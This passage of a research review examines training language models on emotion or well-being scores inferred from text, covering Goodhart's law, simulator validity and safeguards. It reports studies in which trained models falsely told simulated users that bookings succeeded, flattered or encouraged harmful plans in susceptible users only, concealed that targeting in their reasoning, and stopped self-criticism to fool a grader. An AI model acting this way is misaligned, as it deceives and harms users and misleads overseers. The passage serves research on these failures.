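| Trained with GRPO, with planning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |
| Trained with GRPO, no planning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% |

The best version nearly matched the leading commercial models of the time, which were probably far larger. Its score also rose from 37.8 to 62.1 in everyday chats with simulated users who weren't looking for support, and it lost only about one point on a mathematics test. A small model can clearly learn to raise this score a great deal through training.

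The model did so by moving away from structured solutions. After training, it used much more praise and about eight times as much of what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy, which includes expressing agreement with the user's view. It still gave advice only rarely, but simulated users reacted better when it did. That could be a real improvement in tact, since many people dislike advice they didn't ask for. But language models judged all of this, so it isn't independent evidence that people would find the model more helpful.

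The researchers also built a stricter simulated user that reveals less and responds well only when a reply meets its hidden need. With this user, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. Training on the stricter user from the start lowered scores on both tests, and the model with planning reached 44.7 on the strict test and 66.4 on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a demanding user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. If so, developers have a practical reason to train on simulated users who are easy to please, although real people are often reserved about what they need.

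### What "verifiable" means

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable". The term comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer against a known solution or run the code. Wang and colleagues apply the term to their emotion scores because each score follows from fixed reasoning steps about the user's profile and the conversation. They also describe the scores as deterministic, meaning the same conversation always produces the same score.

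Even if that is true, only the simulator's output is repeatable. Unlike the correctness of a proof, a simulated user's emotion score depends on how someone wrote the simulator's instructions. When the researchers showed the same replies, in the same conversations, to the ordinary and the strict simulated users, the score rose after 52.4% of the replies with the ordinary user and 33.1% with the strict one. Neither figure is wrong, because there is no person whose feelings they could be checked against.

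A deterministic score is highly reliable in the sense used for questionnaires, but not necessarily valid. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empathetic dialogue as "inherently non-verifiable", because a good reply has no single correct form. The same user may first need reassurance, then understanding, and later practical guidance.

Wang and colleagues cite a validation of the simulated users by Zhang and colleagues, in which the emotion score correlated at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how well a helper understands and respects a client. DeepSeek-V3 answered the questionnaire in place of a human client. It based its answers on the simulated user's inner thoughts, which it had written itself while deciding on the emotion score. The high correlation shows that the model is consistent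 with itself, and it would probably have been high even if real people reacted quite differently.

*EIBench* provides better evidence because it includes human judgements. Annotators talked to pairs of anonymous models and chose the one that handled the situation better, producing more than 4,000 judgements of 15 models. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.82 with scores from the Qwen3-Max simulator and 0.70 with scores from the DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulator. Scores from simulated users can therefore predict fairly well which models people will consider socially skilled. But the annotators judged conversations based on scenarios, so their choices don't show whether anyone's life improved.

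Both simulators also ranked higher when they played the users themselves. Qwen3-Max came third with its own simulated users and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with its own and tenth with Qwen3-Max's. Training also appears to fit a model partly to the particular simulator used. A larger model that Zhu and colleagues trained with Qwen3-Max scored +28.7 with that simulator, more than any of the 15 existing models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its score rose from +5.8 before training to +18.9, so most of the improvement carried over, but seven of the existing models scored higher.

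### Feelings in the moment and life satisfaction

All of these rewards concern how someone feels during a conversation. Jaques and colleagues scored the sentiment of users' messages. The instructions for RLVER's simulated users define the emotion score as "whether the character enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue", which is close to a rating of the chatbot. *EIBench* adds trust in the model. A person could enjoy every conversation and trust the model completely while their job, marriage and health got worse.

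*PERM* (2026) uses a reward that measures empathy, although its name suggests PERMA. Language models judge each reply and give it three scores, one of which estimates whether the person seeking help would feel understood. The reward combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of about 0.42. Another model judges the reply as a bystander and can penalize it for being poor or padded. This makes it harder to earn a high reward through warmth alone, but the models estimate how a reply will come across to the person receiving it without asking that person.

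Researchers have also done little to check such rewards over longer periods. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *PRMB* that developers already train simulated counsellors with reward models, which are programs that score replies, but that few studies have examined whether the scores are valid for counselling. They built a test from 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, each with six sessions. A reward model sees a summary of the earlier sessions and should prefer the original counsellor's reply to one with a subtle flaw, such as devaluing the client. Three licensed practitioners preferred the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of 200 sampled pairs, so the right answer is usually clear to an expert. Existing reward models were inconsistent at this task. Even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with good counselling practice, not whether the client got better.

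No one appears to have published a system trained on life satisfaction or PERMA scores. One reason is that a reward for single replies has to respond to each of them, while a person's judgement of their whole life should hardly change because of one kind reply from a chatbot. A score that rose after every pleasant reply would be measuring mood. A steadier score would measure life satisfaction better, but it would give the training procedure almost nothing to learn from within a conversation. Some parts of PERMA might be easier to use, since a user may mention that they have rung a friend or finished a piece of work. Even then, the score would depend on what the user chose to report, and a model could learn to encourage such reports.

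## How training can raise the score without raising well-being

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern often breaks down once someone tries to use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded this, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the version about measures that become targets.

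A well-being score relies on a correlation between what people write and how their lives are going. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways such a correlation can fail, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the correlation is imperfect, so that the highest scores are partly due to luck. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation was observed. For example, users who write a little more joyfully than others are probably a little happier, but someone who writes every message in ecstatic capitals may be having a manic episode.

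Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. In adversarial Goodhart, the model being trained manipulates the score. The models in the study were not capable enough to do this, but the paper warned that later ones might be.

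These mechanisms explain why a score fails. The table covers the effects on users, with six ways a well-being score could rise while their lives stay the same or get worse.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Pleasing the user now at a later cost | The model tells a woman that a quarrel was entirely her brother's fault. She writes back gratefully and never rings him. |
| Changing how the user writes | The model jokes in every reply, so the user types "haha" more often. |
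| Lowering the user's standards | A man stops minding his badly paid job because the model keeps telling him that most people never find anything better. |
| Singling out easily pleased users | The model flatters the few people who respond well to flattery and gives everyone else ordinary advice. |
| Fooling the rater | A rater that reads the whole conversation gives high scores when the model describes the user as calm and hopeful. |
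| Faking | An employee learns that her manager sees the score and starts to write cheerfully. |

### A worked example

Suppose a reply's score is the sum of two parts. Benefit, B, is the good the reply does. Flattery, F, is how much more positive the user's next message is just because the reply was pleasing. B and F are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of zero. B has a variance of 1 and F has a variance of 4, so the standard deviation of flattery is twice that of benefit.

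The score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. A reply two standard deviations above average scores 4.47. Flattery accounts for four-fifths of the variance, so the best guess is that it accounts for four-fifths of this reply's score too:

expected benefit = 4.47 × 1/5 ≈ 0.89
expected flattery = 4.47 × 4/5 ≈ 3.58.

If flattery is harmless, choosing high-scoring replies still does some good, though much less than the scores suggest. But if each unit of flattery later lowers the user's well-being by 0.3 units, because she acts on a false view of her situation, the expected net effect is 0.89 − 0.3 × 3.58, or about −0.18, so a reply that scored far above average leaves her slightly worse off. A reply three standard deviations above average would lower her well-being by more, about 0.27 units.

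Training on the score lowers well-being when the harm per unit of flattery exceeds 0.25, which is the variance of benefit divided by the variance of flattery. If replies vary more in flattery relative to benefit, this threshold is lower.

A developer could easily miss this when validating the score. In the example, the score correlates with immediate benefit at 1/√5, or about 0.45, nearly the same as the best LLM rater achieved on a minute of speech. Its correlation with the net effect, including the later harm, is about −0.08. A developer would therefore find support for using the score on the day of the conversation, but not after the harm had occurred.

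The example is simplified. Good advice often pleases people as well, which would make the score safer, while useful criticism often annoys them, which would make it more dangerous. The example also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is fairly favourable. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a measure made up of the true goal plus an independent error. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong one, where it becomes harmful. The measure loses its value only very slowly when errors follow a bell curve. But if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge mistakes are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, the strong law can apply even though the errors are independent of the goal.

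For the heavy-tailed case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be:

smallest safe fraction ≈ √(1/r² − 1).

If the measure correlates with the goal at 0.99, restricting the choice to less than about the top 14% of scores may backfire. At 0.80, the correlation that Kjell and colleagues reached with written answers, the limit is the top 75%, so even mild selection would be risky. At 0.44, the formula gives more than 100%, so no selection is clearly safe. The formula probably exaggerates the danger for scores from 0 to 100, because such scores can't contain unlimited errors. However, the range of the score doesn't limit how much the person being scored can be harmed.

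### Pleasing the user now

The best-documented real case involves user ratings rather than text. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

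In OpenAI's usual tests, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

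Users' words can be as misleading as their ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. Distortion of reality was the most common severe risk, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

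In about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had supported. They wrote things like "you've opened my eyes" and "this makes so much sense". Some then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and some lost money. Most never expressed regret in the conversation. An LLM rater reading only their messages to Claude might well have concluded that the conversations had helped them.

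In about 50 other cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, relatives or others, and often regretted it immediately. Some wrote, "It wasn't me". A score could detect this kind of harm only if the user returned to the same conversation to complain. Sharma and colleagues warn that their classifiers make mistakes and that they could not follow users across conversations, so these cases show that users can express gratitude even when they are harmed, but not how often this happens.

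Cheng and colleagues found that their endorsing model mentioned the other person in a conflict, and that person's point of view, less often than their disapproving model did. This may help explain how pleasing replies do harm, since a user who hears only about her own side may feel better but have less reason to apologise.

### Why training amplifies agreement

A model that sometimes agrees with users' mistakes will do so more often after training if agreement earns more reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out by how much. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. In the idealised form that they analyse, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

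new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training. If every agreeing reply earns the same reward and every correcting reply earns the same lower one, the odds of agreement are multiplied by e^(β × difference in reward).

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). With a difference of 1 and a β of 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.72 and the model agrees 40% of the time. With a β of 2, it agrees 65% of the time. A model that initially agreed one time in a thousand would still agree less than 1% of the time, so models that rarely agree with the false belief are largely protected. In the flattery example, the same formula attributes one fifth of any increase in the score to benefit and four fifths to flattery.

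When rewards vary among the agreeing replies, whether weak training makes agreement more or less common depends on whether agreeing or correcting replies have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

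The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which is a simple way to optimise without training. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply agree with the user's mistake more often on questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others. A developer can therefore predict, before any training, whether optimisation will make agreement more or less common.

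These reward models had learned from people's preferences between replies, not from users' later messages, and the questions had right answers. But the mathematics applies to any reward, so if people write more contentedly after the model agrees with them, a score based on their text also favors agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that feedback favours agreement most when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because that person is likely to share the misconception in it. A score computed from users' own messages may therefore favour agreement more strongly than ratings from other people, since the feedback always comes from the person who asked.

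### Changing what users write, and what they want

The direct effect on wording described earlier can also raise the score without raising well-being. For example, getting a miserable person to say thank you doesn't make them contented, just as padding an answer doesn't make it better.

Steering the conversation towards pleasant subjects has a similar effect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book things such as flights. The booking tool always failed, but the users could not see this. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

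If a model is rewarded for a well-being score inferred from a user's messages, subjects such as a divorce or an unpaid bill might lower its reward. The model could learn to ask about the weekend whenever the user mentions one of these. The user's messages would become more cheerful, but the user would get no help with the problem.

Lowering the user's standards is harder to classify as an error. Life satisfaction can rise because someone's life improves or because they want less from it. Either change would raise both the text-based score and the score on the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Comparing the two scores would therefore expose a mere change in wording, but not lowered standards. Wanting less isn't always bad, and a good therapist may help a patient give up an impossible ambition. But a model trained to raise the score would be rewarded equally for talking people out of ambitions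 they could have achieved.

There is little direct evidence that chatbots do this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the strong form of Goodhart's law can appear even in a very simple simulation where an algorithm's recommendations change the user's preferences. They conclude that tests on fixed data are inadequate, because such data don't change in response to the algorithm. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which Claude had clearly distorted a user's value judgements. However, their method could detect this only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation, and people whose standards have slipped usually don't notice.

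### Singling out the easily pleased

Williams and colleagues found that when only a few users reward flattery, the rest do not necessarily keep the model honest. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings: therapy, booking, advice about risky decisions and political questions. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and some gave a thumbs-up only if the model encouraged them to give in.

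The model behaved well at first in nearly all of these settings. When every user rewarded bad behaviour, it learned to behave badly within a few rounds of training. The researchers then split the therapy users into a small, easily influenced group that rewarded encouragement and a larger group that rewarded sound advice. The background information hinted at which group each user was in, for instance by suggesting that one was gullible and another made decisions independently.

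Even when just 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening for even smaller groups. The reward favours distinguishing between the two groups because a model that treated all users the same way would lose the approval of one of them.

An average score would hide the problem. If training raised the scores of 2% of users by one standard deviation and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by 0.02 standard deviations. By the rule used earlier, detecting that rise would take about 40,000 people per group, and it would look like a small improvement.

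Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the harmful replies either. The model's scores were no different after training in which 2% of users were susceptible. When Williams and colleagues had a model trained with 10% susceptible users write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user's well-being. A developer who checked the reasoning for concern about well-being would have found it even when the replies were harmful.

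The users were language models, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward harmful replies. Real people might reward such replies less consistently. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of users to behave this way, which is plausible because people like being agreed with and often judge advice before they know its consequences. The same harmful behaviour emerged in models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are all small by current standards. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer exchanges would make manipulation worse.

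In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) set up a newer version of the test with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and the reward favoured agreement only if the user trusted AI uncritically. The model had to infer this trust from summaries of past conversations, such as one in which a teacher had an AI grade her students' papers without checking them. The model learned to make this inference, but its written reasoning rarely mentioned why it contradicted some users and not others. Many commercial assistants now remember past conversations, so they have similar clues about their users.

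### Lowering the bar for everyone

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when a model can't tell which users want flattery and so can't single them out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, the small model Wang and colleagues had used, in RLVER's training environment, where the reward is a simulated user's emotion score. They changed only the share of simulated users who privately wanted validation, setting it at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. RLVER's own share is 24.6%, which matches the combined share of its users who want to be told they are blameless and those who want praise.

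Zhang and colleagues then showed the trained models 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum on personal conflicts mentioned earlier. The community had blamed the writer in half of them. Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, judged whether each reply approved of the writer's conduct without naming any fault. On 132 replies where two human annotators agreed, Qwen3.6 gave the same verdict as they did 97% of the time and Gemma-4 did so 96% of the time.

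Before training, the model approved of 34% of the writers who were at fault. After training without validation-seekers, it approved of 34% to 36%. When training included validation-seekers, the approval rate rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share.

The researchers also added requests such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly" to some posts. These requests gave no measurable protection. The table shows the results for writers who were at fault.

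| Rise in approval, in percentage points | Qwen3.6 as judge | Gemma-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Per 10 points of share, no request | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Per 10 points of share, request for honesty | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Average of runs with shares of 24.6% and 50%, no request | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Average of the same runs, request for honesty | 11.1 | 15.0 |

Asking for honesty blocked 13% of the rise in approval, according to the first judge, with a 95% interval from −18% to 34%. The request also had little effect before training, lowering approval by less than 4 points. Someone who asks a model to be frank may therefore trust its approval more without having better reason to.

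### Discrimination and the threshold

Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory to show that the model could still tell right from wrong, even though it approved of people at fault more often. The theory separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. For example, a doctor who starts sending more patients for scans may be as good as before at spotting the sick ones, but more cautious.

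The method converts each approval rate into a position on a bell curve, called z, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

discrimination = z(approval of blameless writers) − z(approval of writers at fault)
threshold = −½ × [z(approval of blameless writers) + z(approval of writers at fault)].

Before training, approval rates were 61% for blameless writers and 34% for those at fault. These give z values of 0.28 and −0.41, so discrimination was about 0.69 and the threshold about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered the threshold by 0.46, according to the first judge. Discrimination didn't fall and may have risen slightly. If it had stayed exactly the same, approval would have risen to about 77% for blameless writers and 52% for those at fault.

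After training, the model still approved of blameless people more often than of guilty ones. But it approved of more people in both groups, so its approval became weaker evidence that a person had done nothing wrong.

### Why hidden and stated goals have different effects

Suppose, with invented figures, that a validation-seeker's reward rises by 0.4 when the model approves of them, while any other user's reward falls by 0.05. If the model can't tell them apart, the average gain from approving more readily is

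0.4 × share of seekers − 0.05 × share of others.

The average gain from more approval is −0.05 with no seekers, about zero with 12%, 0.06 with 24.6% and 0.175 with 50%. A minority who strongly prefer approval can therefore outweigh a majority who mildly prefer the truth, and the reward then favours more approval for everyone. This average doesn't depend on who was at fault, so the threshold for approval falls, while discrimination between users who were at fault and those who weren't can stay the same.

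The simulated users' goals could be predicted from their opening messages with only 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Among training conversations with users who wanted reflection or analysis, the share in which the model approved of the user rose from 71% to 92%. The researchers trained the model with GRPO, which compares its attempts at the same conversation. If none of them challenges the user, the model can't learn that a challenge would have scored higher.

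When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal in words during training, the model could earn both kinds of reward separately. It approved of at least 96% of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others than before training. The user's wishes largely decided the verdict, which is close to the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. When the goals were hidden, training made the model more lenient with everyone. Neither kind of training made approval follow fault more closely.

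Real conversations probably fall between the two. Few people say that they want to be told they were right, but their tone and history may reveal it. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

### A reward computed by reading the conversation

In one part of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated user's emotion score with something especially close to a text-based well-being score: a rating from 1 to 10 by a language model that read the whole conversation. The rater wasn't given the user's goal, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Approval of people who were at fault and had asked for honesty was still 13.1 points higher when 50% of the simulated users were validation-seekers than when none were, compared with 17.4 points higher under the original reward.

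When there were no validation-seekers among the users, training on this rating left approval about the same, so the rater itself seems to have had no strong preference for agreement. Its ratings probably reflected what the users wanted, since it could read their reactions and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the hidden emotion scores. Using a neutral rater therefore doesn't stop training from rewarding agreement when the users themselves reward it.

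### What the usual tests missed

Zhang and colleagues ran three standard tests on the trained models, whose approval of people at fault had risen by 6 to 25 points. A benchmark for social sycophancy showed no rise in validation, because it counts a warm reply as validating even when the reply names the person's fault. Scores on a test of factual sycophancy stayed within about 4 points of the original model's. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the trained models scored between 48 and 58, and the original model scored 50. The EQ-Bench scores showed no pattern related to the share of validation-seekers.

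The researchers also examined public models that other teams had trained for empathy. When people who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models approved of them more often than the original versions did. The rise was only 3 to 6 points for one RLVER model, while Kardia-R1's approval rate went from 30% to 64%. These models differ from their originals in many ways, so the comparison can't show that validation-seekers caused the change. The team had predicted that two of the models would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

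The controlled experiment is much stronger evidence of cause, but it has limits. All the users were simulated, and the model has only 7 billion parameters. A second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar rise, but it also showed a 6-point rise in one run without validation-seekers. Results varied between runs, and one model trained with 50% validation-seekers changed less than one trained with 24.6%. With a third, more lenient judge, the rise was only about 1 point for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. The direction of the effect seems reliable in this setting, but its size in a commercial assistant is unknown.

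*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RLVER's training helps with difficult users, using simulated users who manipulated the model, escalated conflicts and pressed for unconditional validation. Across 480 conversations with eight versions of the models, the best RLVER model reached a final score of 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. It was also better at detecting users' hidden intentions.

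The trained model became better at improving the simulated user's mood, but not measurably better at following how that mood changed during the conversation. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there was none, and S K and colleagues limit their conclusion to this family of simulators. Still, the result fits the idea that a model can learn which replies raise a score without learning much more about the person it is talking to.

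### Fooling the rater

Training can also exploit mistakes in the program that scores the text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) treats search engines and reward models together because both assign scores to text. An attack on such a model succeeds when a worse text scores higher than a better one. Developers can test for this directly, without agreeing on what a perfect score would be. The paper reports that training a scoring model to resist one kind of attack often leaves it vulnerable to others, and that combining several kinds of training works better.

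Deliberate attacks show which errors exist, but a model can learn to exploit such errors in training without planning an attack. If some wording happens to raise the score, training makes replies that contain or encourage that wording more likely. Biddulph and Carroll tested this by having a model solve a word puzzle and then list the weaknesses in its solution. A language model graded the whole answer. Mentioning a weakness in a step made the grader more likely to mark that step as wrong. Optimised models often stopped criticising their solutions, although the instructions explicitly asked for criticism. In general, the reward went up while the quality the researchers wanted went down.

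A well-being rater that reads both the user's and the assistant's messages would have a similar weakness. The assistant could write that the user seems to be doing much better, and the rater might count this as evidence of improved well-being. Scoring only the user's messages prevents this, but the assistant can still influence what the user writes.

Known errors in raters suggest what a model might exploit. Dorn and colleagues tested emotion classifiers that overreacted to profanity. A model rewarded by one of them could raise its score by discouraging users from swearing, or perhaps by nudging speakers of African American Vernacular English towards another way of writing. Errors like these distort the results of a survey, but in training they can also reward the model for changing how users write.

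Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and programming questions. That study used real people, so such behaviour is less likely to be limited to simulated users.

### When people know that they are being scored

The ways of raising the score described so far all depend on the model's behaviour, but people can also change the score themselves once it has consequences. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that Goodhart's law is closely related to Robert Lucas's criticism of economic models, made at about the same time, that people adapt when a government changes its policy. The volunteers who gave researchers access to their Facebook posts had no reason to adapt, because nobody was going to reward or penalise them for sounding happy.

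Many users would have a reason to sound cheerful if an employer or insurer used the scores, and some would have a reason to sound miserable if a low score led to a free counselling session. If one user in ten exaggerated by a full standard deviation in the same direction, the average would shift by 0.1 standard deviations, which is as large as the assistant's true benefit in the earlier trial example.

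Users may also give feedback strategically to influence the model. Williams and colleagues list this among the reasons why ratings can't be taken at face value, since some people may deliberately reward behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. A user who knows that happy messages train the assistant could thank it warmly each time it breaks a rule.

Training can also encourage faking. If users write more cheerfully when they remember that someone is scoring them, replies that remind them will earn more reward. The evidence for all this is indirect, because nobody seems to have tested a text-based well-being score on people who had something to gain from it. People in serious distress may be among those with the most to lose from a low score, and if they hide their distress, the assistant will be less likely to notice that they need help.

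## Proposed safeguards and the objections to using the score at all

Developers have several ways to guard against these failures, but nobody appears to have tested any of them on a system that learns from real users' life satisfaction. The evidence comes from trials that only evaluated models and from training experiments, mostly with simulated users.

| Safeguard | Failure it targets | Evidence so far |
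|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires days or weeks later | Replies that please now and do harm later | Researchers have used them to evaluate models, not to train them |
| A measure kept out of training | A score that rises without any benefit | One such test caught a rise in approval that standard tests missed |
| Auditing the mix of users | A minority's wish for approval affecting everyone | A controlled experiment with simulated users |
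| A limit on how far training moves the model | Garbled or extreme replies | Keeps language realistic but doesn't stop approval from rising |
| A penalty for mirroring emotion | Replies that reinforce distress | None |
| A penalty on agreement | Unwarranted agreement | Helps when choosing among replies, inconsistent in training |

### Asking people later

Sending a questionnaire two weeks after a conversation gives the user time to find out whether the advice worked. It also avoids measuring the immediate effect of a pleasing reply on the user's next message. The delay can change the result, as it did in the British trial of GPT-4o's advice.

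Anderson and colleagues would add questions about the particular decision to the general questionnaires. Someone who asked whether to leave a job could report whether they regret what they did, since a single conversation probably affects that more than it affects their satisfaction with life. *Positive Alignment* recommends considering whether people gain skills and independence, as well as their mood. If an assistant helps a tenant complain to her landlord, the help is a full success by this standard only if it also makes her better able to write the next complaint herself, which her thank-you message might not show.

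Follow-ups can also anchor a text-based score. The developer sends questionnaires to a random sample of users, records the average answer at each level of the score, and repeats this after each round of training. Suppose users who score 60 out of 100 put themselves at 6.5 on the life satisfaction ladder before training and at 6.1 afterwards. The score has become inflated, and the developer can recalibrate it or stop. If answers at that level have a standard deviation of 2, detecting the drop would take about 400 people per round.

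The anchor's accuracy depends on who answers. Suppose half of an assistant's users are doing well and half badly, and that 20% of those doing well reply but only 10% of those doing badly. Two-thirds of the replies then come from users who are doing well. A new version that drives unhappy users away might cut their response rate to 5%, which would raise that share to 80% without making anyone better off. Paying people to answer, whether or not they still use the assistant, would reduce this bias.

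Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are noisy and sparse, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which may also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a good argument for collecting follow-ups, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to use as a reward. A developer who trained on them would also lose them as an independent check, because the model could learn to raise users' answers, for example by reminding users how lucky they are.

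### Keeping a measure out of training

A developer can train on one measure and use another only for checking. This works best when the two measures have different errors. A second LLM rater that reads the same messages will probably share many of the training measure's errors, while reports from friends or records of what people did are more independent.

A check also has to test for the specific failure it is meant to catch. Zhang and colleagues caught the rise in approval by testing the model separately on people who were at fault. Anderson and colleagues want companies to rerun the same scenarios after every major update and compare results across groups of users, since a model might challenge some groups and flatter others.

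A measure kept out of training can still lose its value if developers use it to choose between models. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 versions will score about 1.9 standard deviations above their average. If half the variance in those scores is noise, half of that lead will be luck. Developers who repeat this selection many times are optimising for the measure, though more slowly than training would. They would need a new sample, and occasionally a new measure, for the final check.

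### Changing the mix of users

Zhang and colleagues call for developers to audit and report the mix of users in training as they would a reward function. They also suggest adding users who reward being challenged. In the previous section's invented example, more approval lowered the reward by an average of 0.05 among users who weren't seeking validation. If new users raised that average loss to 0.15, the share of validation-seekers needed for more approval to increase the average reward would rise from 11% to 27%, which is above RLVER's 24.6%. Nobody has tested this remedy.

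The mix is harder to control with real users. A developer can't directly count the people who privately want validation, and even the simulated users' opening messages were a poor guide to their goals. Removing everyone who seeks reassurance would also be a mistake, because some of them have done nothing wrong and deserve to be told so.

### Limiting how far training moves the model

Jaques and colleagues penalized their chatbots for drifting from the original model, to keep their language realistic. This penalty discourages all large changes, so it makes a bad change smaller without altering its direction. In the earlier example, strong training raised a model's agreement with a false belief from 20% to 65%. Much weaker training (β = 0.5) would still raise it to 29%.

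Zhang and colleagues found that, among models equally far from the original, those that had trained with more validation-seekers approved of people at fault more often. Without validation-seekers, approval stayed within 3 percentage points of the original at every distance. The rise in approval was therefore not just a side effect of moving far from the original model. A tight limit on that distance would have held back useful changes as well as harmful ones.

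### Penalising emotional mirroring

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, worry about assistants that reflect a young person's anxiety back and make it seem justified. They argue that the adults who rate replies prefer soothing ones, while adolescents need some friction to learn to manage their own feelings. Their proposed reward is

reward = helpfulness − λ × max(0, similarity − τ).

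Similarity compares the sentiment of the user's message with that of the reply, and reaches 1 when they match completely. Jiao and colleagues suggest λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, so a reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. Replies below 0.3 lose nothing, so the penalty does not push the model to become cheerful whenever the user is miserable. The largest possible penalty is 0.07. If helpfulness ran from 0 to 1, a mirroring reply would need only a slightly higher helpfulness rating to outscore an unpenalized one.

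Jiao and colleagues also propose an AI rater that would prefer replies that separate feelings from facts and encourage people to solve their own problems. A classifier would switch the model to a more detached style when the user seemed very upset. They report no experiments on these proposals and call their values for λ and τ a "theoretical baseline". They plan to start with experts judging 500 pairs of replies, then use simulated users, and finally involve adolescents.

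The penalty also targets the wrong thing if the aim is to prevent unwarranted agreement. The reply "That sounds awful, but you did read her diary" names the user's fault, yet it may be penalised for matching the user's distress. "You were completely right!" may escape the penalty because its tone differs from that of an angry message. When Zhang and colleagues had people check 150 replies, one annotator found 52 that were warm and also named the writer's fault. Penalising warmth could discourage such replies.

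Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a detached model might respond insensitively to someone in acute distress, so they want crisis safeguards to override it. They also concede that users might leave for a more flattering rival, and that the emphasis on objectivity and self-reliance reflects Western traditions that other cultures may not share.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty only when a reply agrees with a false belief:

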